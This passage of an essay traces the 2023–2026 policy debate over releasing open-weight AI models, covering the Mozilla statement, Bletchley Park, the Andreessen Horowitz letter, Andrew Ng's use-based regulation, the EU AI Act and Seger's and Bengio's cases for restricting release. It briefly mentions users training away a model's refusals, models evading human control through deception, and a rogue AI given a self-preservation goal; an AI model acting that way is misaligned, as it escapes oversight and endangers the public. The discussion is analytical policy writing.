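They disagreed on how to release AI models. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) reported that some people in the field wanted developers to release models in stages, others cared more about openness in areas such as data or hardware, and others wanted every part of an AI system to be as open as possible. In February 2024, the organisers brought together more than 40 people, including LeCun, Kak and Raji, to work on a common framework. The list of participants included nobody from Mistral or Andreessen Horowitz.

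The coalition was more deeply divided over regulation. At the time of the summit, François, Nelson, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League also signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), which the AI Now Institute announced as a call for "regulation to protect the public". The communiqué's signatories objected to treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts on risk, because this would concentrate power further and produce rules that do not fit the problem. They made no exception for companies that publish their models' weights. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so not all the signatories dismissed such risks.

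This makes the Mozilla statement weak evidence of what its signatories thought about any actual bill. If a senator had asked them whether developers should have to test their models before release, their answers would have ranged from a firm yes to a firm no. The list of signatories does show that critics of Meta were also worried about limits on open models, at a time, in the autumn of 2023, when opposition to such limits was easy to describe as Meta's lobbying.

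### What Mozilla wanted

Mozilla had its own stake in AI regulation, having started Mozilla.ai in March 2023 to build trustworthy open-source AI tools independently of the technology giants (Surman and Draief, 2023, *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*). If governments had required a licence to enter the market, Mozilla would have been one of the small developers that had to get one. But it was also a non-profit foundation that had campaigned on privacy for years, and its policy in 2023 looked little like that of a company trying to avoid rules.

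Surman told the Senate in his submission that "regulation is needed", and soon. He wanted a federal privacy law, stronger enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, and well-funded regulators who could hire technical experts. He said that small firms and open-source developers should also face oversight and binding rules. He opposed "effectively banning" open approaches over hypothetical future harms, and contrasted such a ban with minimum standards of responsible release for every project, open or closed. He did not say what the standards should be, or what should happen to a model that failed to meet them.

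Surman explained his view of liability using the example of a chatbot for people with mental health problems. A company fine-tunes a leading AI laboratory's model and offers it to patients, and the chatbot gives harmful advice. He thought the law should not blame only the company. Some faults, such as bias or a tendency to make things up, are in the model from the start, and the laboratory that trained it is usually better placed to correct them. Other faults arise only when the model is used with vulnerable patients. He therefore wanted to spread liability along the whole chain, and told senators to be sceptical of anyone who said that AI should be regulated only at the point of use.

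LeCun had taken nearly the opposite position a week earlier, writing that governments should regulate products but not research and development. Under Surman's scheme, Meta could share the blame for harm done by a hospital's chatbot built on Llama. Both men signed the same statement within days of taking these positions.

Surman also warned senators that "powerful commercial interests" could co-opt open source, and that many companies were using talk of openness as a facade. He said that a small non-profit research group and a large technology company that releases open models "as part of its broader business strategy" differ in their ability to comply with rules. He did not name Meta, but in the autumn of 2023 the second description fitted it better than any other company. He asked for a proportionate approach to liability, with special care for public-interest and community projects. A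 law based on this approach might have protected EleutherAI and left Meta with most of the duties of a closed developer.

In their article for Mozilla, Surman and François argued for competition policy alongside regulation. They pointed out that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and that Google had bought DeepMind years before. They wanted governments to enforce existing competition laws and adopt rules that bind dominant firms in advance, like those in a British bill on digital markets. They admitted that open source is no panacea and that companies can misuse it to consolidate their power. Their proposal addresses concentration more fully than LeCun's, since free model weights do little for a start-up if the same few companies own the data centres and can buy any successful rival.

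They described the threat less carefully. They wrote that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would "shut down open-source AI", and linked, among other sources, to a report on Altman's Senate testimony in May. Altman's proposal might have closed the most powerful open models, but it would not have shut down open-source AI as a whole.

They liked the Executive Order because it addressed present harms, encouraged the FTC to promote competition, and told the Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of open weights. They called this kind of consultation "exactly the goal" of the joint statement, though Biden had signed the order before the statement came out. Mozilla still thought the governments had done too little. In an undated petition after the order and the summit, it asked supporters to press for "more binding rules, and not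 just lofty declarations of intent".

### Open models at Bletchley Park

The British government limited the summit to "frontier" AI, by which it mainly meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the best ones available. Most open models of 2023 were well behind GPT-4 and fell outside the definition, so anything the delegates said about openness mainly concerned models that developers might release later.

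The coalition was represented at the UK government's summit on AI safety. *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Mozilla Foundation, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and Columbia University among the guests. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, another signatory, chaired a roundtable on risks to society. Her group applied the language of the extinction debate to known risks from frontier AI, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

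The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed on 1 November, takes no position on open weights. It commits the signatories to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and leaves each country to choose its own rules. The summit's roundtables discussed the issue more fully, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accepted that open models help transparency and research, but expressed "particular concern" that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Yi said in his closing remarks that his generation of computer scientists had benefited greatly from Linux, but that he doubted whether the open-source approach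 could continue with very large models.

The scientists' roundtable asked colleagues to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and added that the size of a model matters. It also warned against the concentration of power seen on the internet, which was one of the Mozilla coalition's main fears. However, it wanted models to have "non-removable off switches", but nobody in 2023 knew how to build one into weights that users can alter. The roundtable on national policy was asked to discuss licensing and open-source models, but its published summary mentions neither. The group either spent its time on other things or reached no agreement.

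On the second day of the summit, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded "a debate about open-source models", which might bring particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency. The debate is listed among more ambitious ideas for later summits. Another idea on the list is that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and make it pass through "gates" before deployment. This would affect open models more than anything in the item on open source, because their developers would have to prove that the models stayed safe after other people had fine-tuned them.

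The delegates did not divide neatly into open and closed camps. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, wanted AI to be available to the public "under open-source terms", ITPro reported, while his compatriot Yi worried about releasing it that way. The UK government (2023) announced on 2 November that Meta and Mistral had joined OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in a statement on testing the next generation of models for risks to security and society. The two companies most associated with open weights were willing to work with governments on testing, at least while it was voluntary.

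There is little sign that the Mozilla statement changed any of this. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) dates from 16 October, two weeks before the statement, and the government had already put open source on the agenda of Yi's roundtable. The summaries do not mention the statement. They do mention transparency and innovation, but Meta had been making those arguments since the summer, and delegates from Meta and Mozilla could repeat them in person.

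Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, is the person the letter most likely persuaded, but he probably would have said the same without it. He told Politico that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", and Wodecki called him a high-profile backer of the open-source side. His stated reason, which the signatories had not mentioned, was that AI should spread to the developing world, and his government had announced a week earlier that it would not rush to regulate.

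Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* later complained that open-source AI had been "framed as a risk" at Bletchley and praised the 2025 summit in Paris for a "major shift". The complaint is a little unfair to the British summaries, which also listed benefits, but Yi's roundtable did put the risk first. By then the coalition had a more direct way to influence a host government's agenda than an open letter with 1,821 signatures. Mozilla and Columbia had held a second meeting, on safety tools for open models, in San Francisco in November 2024 as an official event in the lead-up to the Paris summit. Anne Bouverot, who had signed the statement in 2023, was the French president's special envoy for the summit.

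Part of the coalition has since moved on to specific requests. In November 2025 Mozilla, Mistral, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and others sent European leaders the five-point plan in the Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, whose requests include access to public-sector data for developers of open-source AI. In June 2026 Surman still linked openness to safety in Fortune (2026), but much of his case was now about business and national independence. He cited a study by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which open models' share of the text processed rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025.

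## Investors, startups and European governments: regulate uses, not models

Surman wanted the developers of AI models to share responsibility for harm with the companies that build on them, but a group of investors and start-up founders wanted governments not to regulate the models themselves. They argued that harm comes from how people use a model, so the rules should cover uses such as medical devices, lending or weapons, regardless of the software involved. They made this argument to the White House in November 2023, too late to affect the Executive Order. In Europe, negotiators were still writing the law, and three governments made the same argument that month.

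### The letter to President Biden

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter to the president on 3 November 2023, four days after he signed the order. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter, as did LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. The Press Herald also named Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the coding start-up Replit, and Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". The letter had fewer than two dozen signatories, and none of the consumer advocates or auditors who had supported Mozilla were prominent among them.

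The signatories objected to the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". It roughly covered large models that could make it much easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also covered models that someone could easily modify to do these things. The signatories thought this was so broad that it would cover the models of small companies and much of the industry. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

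They also feared that restrictions on open-source AI would follow. They wrote that American policy had long supported open-source software and that limits would weaken cybersecurity. In their view, if developers had to prove their models safe, only a handful of large technology companies could do so. McNamara (2023), an engineer who said he had signed, added in the blog post *Open Source AI* that closed models often lack oversight and may hide dangers.

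The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered the letter in *AI #37*, his weekly newsletter. He called it a vast improvement on most advocacy for open source, and he agreed that the order defined "AI" badly, too broadly in some ways and with loopholes in others. But he asked which of the three dangerous abilities the signatories thought small companies should be free to release in a model without reporting their precautions. The signatories had not said, and had not proposed another definition. He also pointed out that the order required companies to report their safety tests but not to run any, so a company could comply by emailing the government that it had done none.

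Mowshowitz was more convincing on the cost of reporting. The duty applied only above a compute threshold that no publicly known model had reached, and a start-up that could afford to train a model above it could afford the paperwork. The signatories had a stronger point about modification, though they barely developed it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot know every way others might alter them, so it would struggle to show that the model fell outside the definition. Mowshowitz accepted this but drew the opposite conclusion, that testers should examine an open model together with any reasonably cheap modification of it, because that is what the developer is releasing.

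The letter also contained a false statement. People who worry about AI safety often call models "black boxes", because nobody can trace how the weights produce a particular answer. The signatories told the president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which they said ensured the integrity of open-source models. Neel Nanda, who leads research on this problem at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was untrue, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, If Anyone Builds It's companion page to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Casado, who had made the same claim at a Senate forum, later conceded the point when pressed. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter and did not care much about that issue.

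The mistake matters because this was the letter's main technical assurance that open models were safe. It would have been weak even if true, since a researcher who understood a model's workings perfectly still could not stop someone else from retraining it. LeCun's signature is hard to explain, because he knew the field as well as anyone and had not made the claim in his own testimony six weeks earlier.

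Horowitz took the case to Washington in person early in 2024. He told Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, had used almost the same words in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. Horowitz thought the compute threshold would be too hard to enforce, and suggested authenticating content with a digital key that thousands of independent validators would check. This might help people recognise faked videos but would do nothing about a model that helps to design a weapon. He blamed his own side for missing the first round of the debate, and said the firm would start donating to election campaigns.

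In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) raised similar objections to SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, telling the bill's sponsor that it would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky ways.

### Motors, blenders and wrenches

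In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Andrew Ng distinguished models from uses more carefully than the investors had. The forum, which he attended on 6 December 2023, was a closed meeting with senators about the risks of AI. He called an AI model a technology, like Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor. Blenders and electric cars are applications of the motor. He argued that a government can list the dangers of each application and write rules against them, but cannot sensibly do this for motors in general. He likewise wanted rules to make medical devices safe and lending software fair, but none for the AI models inside them.

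Ng used the same motor comparison to argue against compute thresholds. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. A small AI model can give bad medical advice just as a large one can. He proposed basing duties on an application's nature and reach, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would face much stricter transparency rules than a research project with 100. In 2023 this rule would have fallen most heavily on OpenAI and left new companies alone until they grew, which counters the charge that he simply wanted to spare the industry.

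Reach is a poor guide to the rarest and worst harms, however. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, one user would be enough. The motor comparison has a related weakness, because the people who proposed compute thresholds were worried about a model that supplies expertise, which a motor does not. Ng replied that advice is the easy part of making a bioweapon. ChatGPT can tell a person how to win an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one remains very hard. Most of the biologists he had asked thought that making a bioweapon would stay hard even with AI. That is a reasonable argument about the models of 2023, but it depends on the models' capabilities, which Ng did not want regulators to use as a trigger.

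Ng also tried to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction. He imagined a leading AI system adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 chance in 1,000), other systems failing to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the rogue system gaining the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million over a century. He presented the calculation as an illustration of method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. Raising each estimate tenfold makes the result a thousand times higher, or 1 in 10,000. The steps are also connected, since a system able to obtain such weapons would probably be good at avoiding detection. Still, few of the people warning about extinction had set out their own steps in a form others could check, and Ng wanted Congress to fund government scientists to do this properly.

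IBM had made the same distinction in May, calling it "precision regulation", when Christina Montgomery compared AI to a wrench. She wanted impact assessments and the strictest rules for the uses that pose the greatest risk to people, and a requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The policy suited IBM, which sold AI tools to businesses and had no consumer chatbot to compete with OpenAI's. It also left many of the duties to IBM's customers, since they were the ones putting AI to use.

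Ng has since accepted a little more regulation of models. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (June 2026), he called a new White House order with guidance for builders of frontier models "a close call" but a reasonable compromise.

### A medical chatbot

In November 2023 Ng gave the example of a medical device that uses a foundation model to talk to patients. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model into a chatbot that advises people whether they need a doctor. A hospital puts the chatbot on its website, where it recommends rest to a patient who describes chest pain.

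The start-up and the hospital are in the best position to prevent this. They know patients will rely on the answers. They can test the chatbot on thousands of past cases, make it refer patients with symptoms of a heart attack to a nurse, and take it offline if it fails. The developer of the model may not know the chatbot exists. If a medical device regulator can demand evidence that the product works, it does not need to know how many calculations went into training the model.

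Other faults originate in the model itself, which may invent drug doses, or understand patients less well in some languages because its training data contained little of them. The start-up can reduce both problems by checking doses against a database and fine-tuning on more examples. But it cannot easily find out what was in the original data, and it may miss a weakness the developer already knows about. A modest duty on the developer to publish its test results and describe its data would make the start-up's job easier. It would also help hundreds of other companies building on the same model, which would not have to repeat the work.

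Somebody could also download the same model, train away its refusals and ask it for help growing a dangerous virus. The medical device regulator would never hear about it, because no hospital, product or patient is involved. Criminal law can punish the person afterwards, and controls on laboratories and suppliers of genetic material may stop the attempt. If those controls fail, the developer is the only party that could have acted earlier, by testing the model before publishing it and withholding it if necessary.

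Rules on uses therefore work well against careless businesses that a regulator can find, the source of most AI harm in 2023, but badly against people who are hiding. Ng and the investors could still argue that models gave such people too little help to justify any duty on developers, but that claim about marginal risk does not follow from the distinction between technology and application.

### Open developers and the EU AI Act

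The European Commission's original AI Act mostly graded duties by use, as Ng wanted. ChatGPT became famous while the text was still under negotiation, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of foundation models. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), this addition prompted six organisations to publish a joint paper on 26 July. The six were Open Future, a European think tank; GitHub, a code-hosting site; Hugging Face; EleutherAI; Creative Commons; and LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data.

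Their requests were much narrower than those in the letter to Biden. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* records that they asked for "proportional requirements" that would treat open projects differently. They did not ask the Parliament to drop its rules for foundation models. They also wanted the law to state that a developer does not take on the Act's duties merely by collaborating on open-source components and placing them in a public repository. They made these requests because, according to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the Act might regulate upstream projects, whose components other developers build on, as if they were commercial products or AI systems already in use.

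EleutherAI's example was the Parliament's proposal that developers disclose how much energy they used in training. EleutherAI rented its computers from cloud companies, which would not share some of that information because they considered it proprietary. Google, which owns its data centres, could easily have complied. This is better evidence that a rule can favour incumbents than anything the investors reported to Biden. A simple remedy would be to require the information from whoever has it.

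### Mistral and the three governments

Mistral had more at stake in the negotiations than a non-profit, and better access to a government. In June 2023 Cédric O, the former minister who represented Mistral on Mozilla's list of signatories, helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives criticised the Parliament's draft. Aleph Alpha, another developer of foundation models, lobbied the German government.

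In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper obtained by Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). They argued, as Ng had, that the risk lies in applications of AI rather than in the technology. Developers would publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits, but Euractiv (2023) reported that the governments wanted no sanctions at first, which makes it unclear how the codes would have been mandatory.

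The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could endanger the whole Act. Lobbying was probably not the only cause, since France had wanted a national champion in AI for years and its digital minister had signed the Mozilla statement. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act weakened in this way would be "a historic failure".

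In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng wrote that France and Germany had objected "with good reason" to burdens on companies that build foundation models. He added that countries other than the United States had a particular interest in open source, because restrictions would make it harder for them to catch up. He also reported that few of the senior American officials he met took extinction seriously. They tended to roll their eyes at the subject and worried about disinformation, while others in Washington worried about foreign adversaries. He thought European officials took extinction more seriously. If he was right about the Americans, fear of extinction explains less of the American pressure on open models than he and LeCun had claimed.

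### What the Act requires of open models

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed to keep binding duties on models but to make them lighter for most open ones. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open licence, along with details of the model's architecture and use. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The summary is useful to a business like the medical start-up, which cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on.

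The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that all these duties apply to open models too. The Act presumes systemic risk above a compute threshold that is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. The three governments had therefore lost their argument for regulating uses rather than models, and Europe had adopted the measure that Ng compared to horsepower. The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

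Developers can still legally release an open model above the threshold without a licence. It is harder for them to keep reducing the risks of copies they no longer control, so in practice they have to do most of that work before publication.

The Act may also affect smaller developers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who post models and code on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers may be liable under it, although the Act's drafters promised not to interfere with research. GitHub and its partners raised much the same concern in 2023.

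### Start-ups and large firms

In February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the AI Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. On the same day, Mistral released its strongest model so far but did not publish its weights. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a company that had campaigned as Europe's open alternative had in effect lobbied for American technology giants.

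Mistral had its own reason to oppose the rules, independent of Microsoft, because they would have applied to its products. Microsoft had also publicly taken the other side. When the Press Herald asked the company about the investors' complaints in November 2023, it pointed to testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, supported licensing. Casado told the Press Herald that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which Big Tech had helped to finance, did not represent most of the people who had built the industry. Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, complained that governments had hardly heard from smaller companies.

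The critics had a stronger case about effects than about motives. Ng's rule based on reach, or the proportional duties that EleutherAI wanted, would have eased the burden on small developers and left large ones with obligations. A code of conduct without sanctions would have eased it for developers of every size, and Google and OpenAI, which had the most powerful models, had far more to gain from that than Mistral did.

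Investors and large firms have since moved closer together. In November 2024, Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024), a joint policy statement with Andreessen Horowitz, asked regulators to permit both proprietary and open-source models and not to favour any one platform. Both companies signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July 2026, as did IBM and Mistral. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that he did not support a ban on open models and called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed.

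## The case for restricting the release of powerful open models

Amodei's position in 2026, that governments should test powerful models instead of banning open ones, is close to what several researchers had argued in 2023. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI models may soon give a large number of people the means to cause harm on a mass scale.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer put in.
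3. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back.
4. Somebody should therefore check a very capable model for dangerous abilities before its developer publishes it, and should be able to stop the release.

The case for restricting release requires only one malicious person with a helpful model. It does not depend on extinction or on machines that want power, so LeCun's point that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate does not answer it.

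### Why the number of users matters

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Elizabeth Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and her co-authors came mostly from universities and policy institutes. The paper concerns models that match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks, and harms such as new biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

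They thought that the models of 2023 were arguably still below the most dangerous level. They called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous enough to need precautions, though in a footnote they declined to predict how risky it would be. The two statements are compatible, because people can take precautions against a danger without predicting that it will occur. But the argument starts from a precautionary assumption, which a reader who thinks the danger is remote can reject.

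Publishing a powerful model's weights removes the biggest obstacle to using it, the cost of making it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Anyone could then rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Some attacks might need only a few useful answers from a model, such as one that reveals a critical flaw in a system society relies on.

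Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, put the point about numbers into a formula in June 2023. He asked experts to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build an AI that outperforms people at a vast range of tasks.
- B: given A, someone would deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerous, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
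- D: existing defences would protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio added that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much.

If a million people have a dangerous model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking with it, the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. With a thousand people, it is about 0.1%.

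The calculation treats the strength of society's defences as fixed. Advocates of openness disagree because they think wide access improves defences by letting more people study the model and build protections. Bengio accepted that a large and varied set of safe AI systems would help to counter a rogue one. He wanted to restrict access only for superhuman systems that nobody had shown to be safe.

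### A release that nobody can undo

A company can publish a withheld model later, but it cannot take back one it has already published. If nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, this difference favours waiting, even when the model is probably safe. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted to keep dangerous models closed "at least initially", and thought that some might become safe to publish as society's defences improved.

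Because the release of an open model cannot be reversed, its publisher also has to foresee abilities that even honest testing may miss. Seger and colleagues noted that people sometimes discover new abilities in a model many months after its release, by finding better prompts or connecting it to other software.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because businesses and researchers go without the model. If a rival releases an equally capable one a month later, the delay has postponed public access to those abilities by only a month. LeCun feared that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which might also be hard to undo. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for a model with abilities that no open rival has, and weak for one that only matches what people can already download.

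The usual reply is that publication helps defenders more than attackers, and LeCun cited Linux as an example. Seger and colleagues agreed that this is often true of software, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway and patches are easy to make and deliver. But researchers may not know what causes a fault in a model, and a repair may only partly work. Safety updates also tend to remove abilities, so even harmless users, such as people who make nude art with an image generator, have a reason to keep the old version. Because the balance varies with the model and the kind of attack, Seger and colleagues concluded only tentatively that open models favour attackers.

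Developers can deal with some dangers before training a model, by leaving harmful material out of its data. Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, found that users could easily disable its safety filter, so it removed inappropriate pictures from the training data of later versions. A model that never learned to do something harmful is safer to publish than one trained to refuse. This is harder in biology, because knowledge that helps make a weapon may also help make a vaccine.

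### Alternatives to publishing the weights

Seger and colleagues wrote that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. They credited it with letting outsiders test models, speeding up useful work, and spreading control over the technology. For very capable models, they looked for safer ways to get the same benefits.

Outside testing was the easiest benefit of open release to replace. A developer could release a model in stages, beginning with smaller versions behind an API, and watch for misuse before going further. It could also pay independent testers or offer rewards to members of the public who found faults. OpenAI had tried rewards with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, though few revealed problems its own testers had missed. For research that needed more than prompts and replies, Seger and colleagues suggested a special API with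 fewer limits on fine-tuning, or letting vetted researchers download the weights.

Meta had tried the last of these with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent. They proposed careful vetting and a unique fingerprint in each copy of the weights, which might identify who leaked a model but would not undo the leak. They also saw that companies would tend to give access to friendly researchers, so they suggested that an independent body choose who gets it.

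They accepted that open weights are most useful for finding new applications, because developers can adapt and test a model thoroughly. As substitutes, they proposed plug-ins, which the model's owner or an auditor could review, and downloads limited to approved developers. Both leave a start-up dependent on someone else's permission, which the investors and Mozilla objected to.

They argued that open release does less to spread control over AI than its supporters suppose. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, and the original developer can absorb the improvements that others make to a published one. They preferred to give the public a say in decisions about AI, for example through citizens' assemblies, boards chosen with public involvement, or ordinary regulation. These measures would give people who never write software some influence over AI, which publishing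 a model's weights does not, but they would not give programmers in places like Nairobi a model to build on.

Seger and colleagues made mild recommendations, which they summed up as "make open-source decisions with care". They said developers should assess the risks before publishing a very capable model, and let testers fine-tune it to see what others could turn it into. Industry, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree which parts of a model are safe to share. Governments should step in through liability, licences or fines when the stakes are high enough. They pointed out that liability works only after the harm, so only regulation can enforce a check before release. They did not recommend a particular mix of laws or say what level of risk would justify refusal.

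### A ban, a review and a danger threshold

LeCun, Surman and François had all warned of attempts to ban or shut down open AI, but the people they had in mind wanted quite different things.

Geoffrey Hinton came closest to wanting a ban. A month after leaving Google in 2023, he said at Cambridge that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things", as Tech Monitor reported. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that in February 2024 he urged regulators to focus on keeping large language models closed. He compared publishing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. The newspaper's headline called this a ban, but the newspaper did not quote him using that word. His comparison was about big models, which leaves room for releasing small ones.

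The comparison to nuclear weapons proves little. They have almost no peaceful use, and everyone knows what they can do, whereas people disagree about whether a given model is dangerous at all. Bengio made a better comparison when he told senators that governments know where uranium is. Uranium is useful as well as dangerous, so governments track it and decide who may have it.

In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien 2023), two other critics objected to the open models of the day. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that had long criticised Meta's social media practices, called it "completely irresponsible" to deploy such models to the public while no guardrails were in place. Her objection would have covered Llama 2, but would no longer apply once there were adequate guardrails. David Evan Harris, a scholar at Berkeley, said that people could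 use existing models for election disinformation. He mentioned the film *Oppenheimer* as a reminder to think twice about how widely to share a discovery, but did not propose a particular rule.

In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) asked the Senate in October 2023 to require independent audits and a licence before anyone deployed a highly capable general-purpose system, open or closed. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable. Auditors would consider the risk of publishing the weights, which he called "an irreversible act", and the licence could limit publication. In principle, an open developer could still pass the review.

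Bengio's proposals changed over the year. In July, Bengio (2023) suggested in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that only licensed people and organisations should have access to trained models "beyond a critical threshold of competency". He compared this to the small number of people allowed to fly passenger jets. His proposal left open models below the threshold alone, but would have made it impossible to release more capable models publicly, since the public has no licence.

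By December, Bengio had left more room for openness. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said that a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful frontier model could be open-sourced. But he also wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to show that the systems were safe before full training and deployment, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. An open developer would find this hard to do if it had to prove that every altered copy was safe.

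Seger and colleagues, like Altman in May, wanted limits only on future models above some level of danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reasoned similarly about OpenAI's own decisions. He told The Verge in March 2023 that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly. Boucher quotes the remark in *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*. Sutskever said that if AI was going to become unbelievably powerful, it made no sense to open-source it. At Stanford the next month, he gave the example of an AI that could set up its own biological laboratory. In these interviews he was defending what OpenAI did and did not ask for a law that would bind Meta.

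Most of these proposals would therefore not have restricted the open models of 2023. Meta and Mozilla still had reason to worry, because governments could later lower a threshold set for future models, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had already named GPT-4.

### Whether they served the large companies

The charge of self-interest fits Sutskever best, and he partly admitted it. He told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI had kept quiet about how it built GPT-4 mainly because the field was competitive. At Stanford he said there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source" as well as the longer-term danger. His safety argument might be right, but his word alone is not a good reason to believe it. Boucher, a blogger, thought Sutskever had accidentally made a strong case against letting any for-profit company control such a powerful technology.

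The charge does not fit the academics well. Bengio and Tegmark were professors, Hinton had left Google, and none of Seger's co-authors listed an AI developer as an affiliation. Some of them also wanted restrictions that would have hurt OpenAI and Google more than Meta. In an open letter that gathered more than 30,000 signatures, Tegmark's institute had asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In his Senate statement, Tegmark opposed any licence for "uncontrollable" AI until adequate protections existed, and said the leading companies' stated goal was to build it.

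Bengio wanted governments to be able to stop a company from developing or deploying an advanced model. He also thought that one closed system far ahead of the rest would be dangerous, because a government might seize it or its owner might lose control of it. To prevent this, he proposed several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies, which would share information and could defend against a rogue system. In July he had suggested that many licence holders should have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, and OpenAI was unlikely to have wanted such measures for itself.

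Hinton told his Cambridge audience that it might work out better if a few big companies, preferably in several countries, developed dangerous AI and learned to control it. He wanted governments to force those companies to work on safety, but he accepted the concentration of power that LeCun feared. Seger and colleagues conceded that companies could use talk of safety to get ahead of their competitors. Even if supporters of the rules had good motives, the rules might still have helped the largest firms.

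### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

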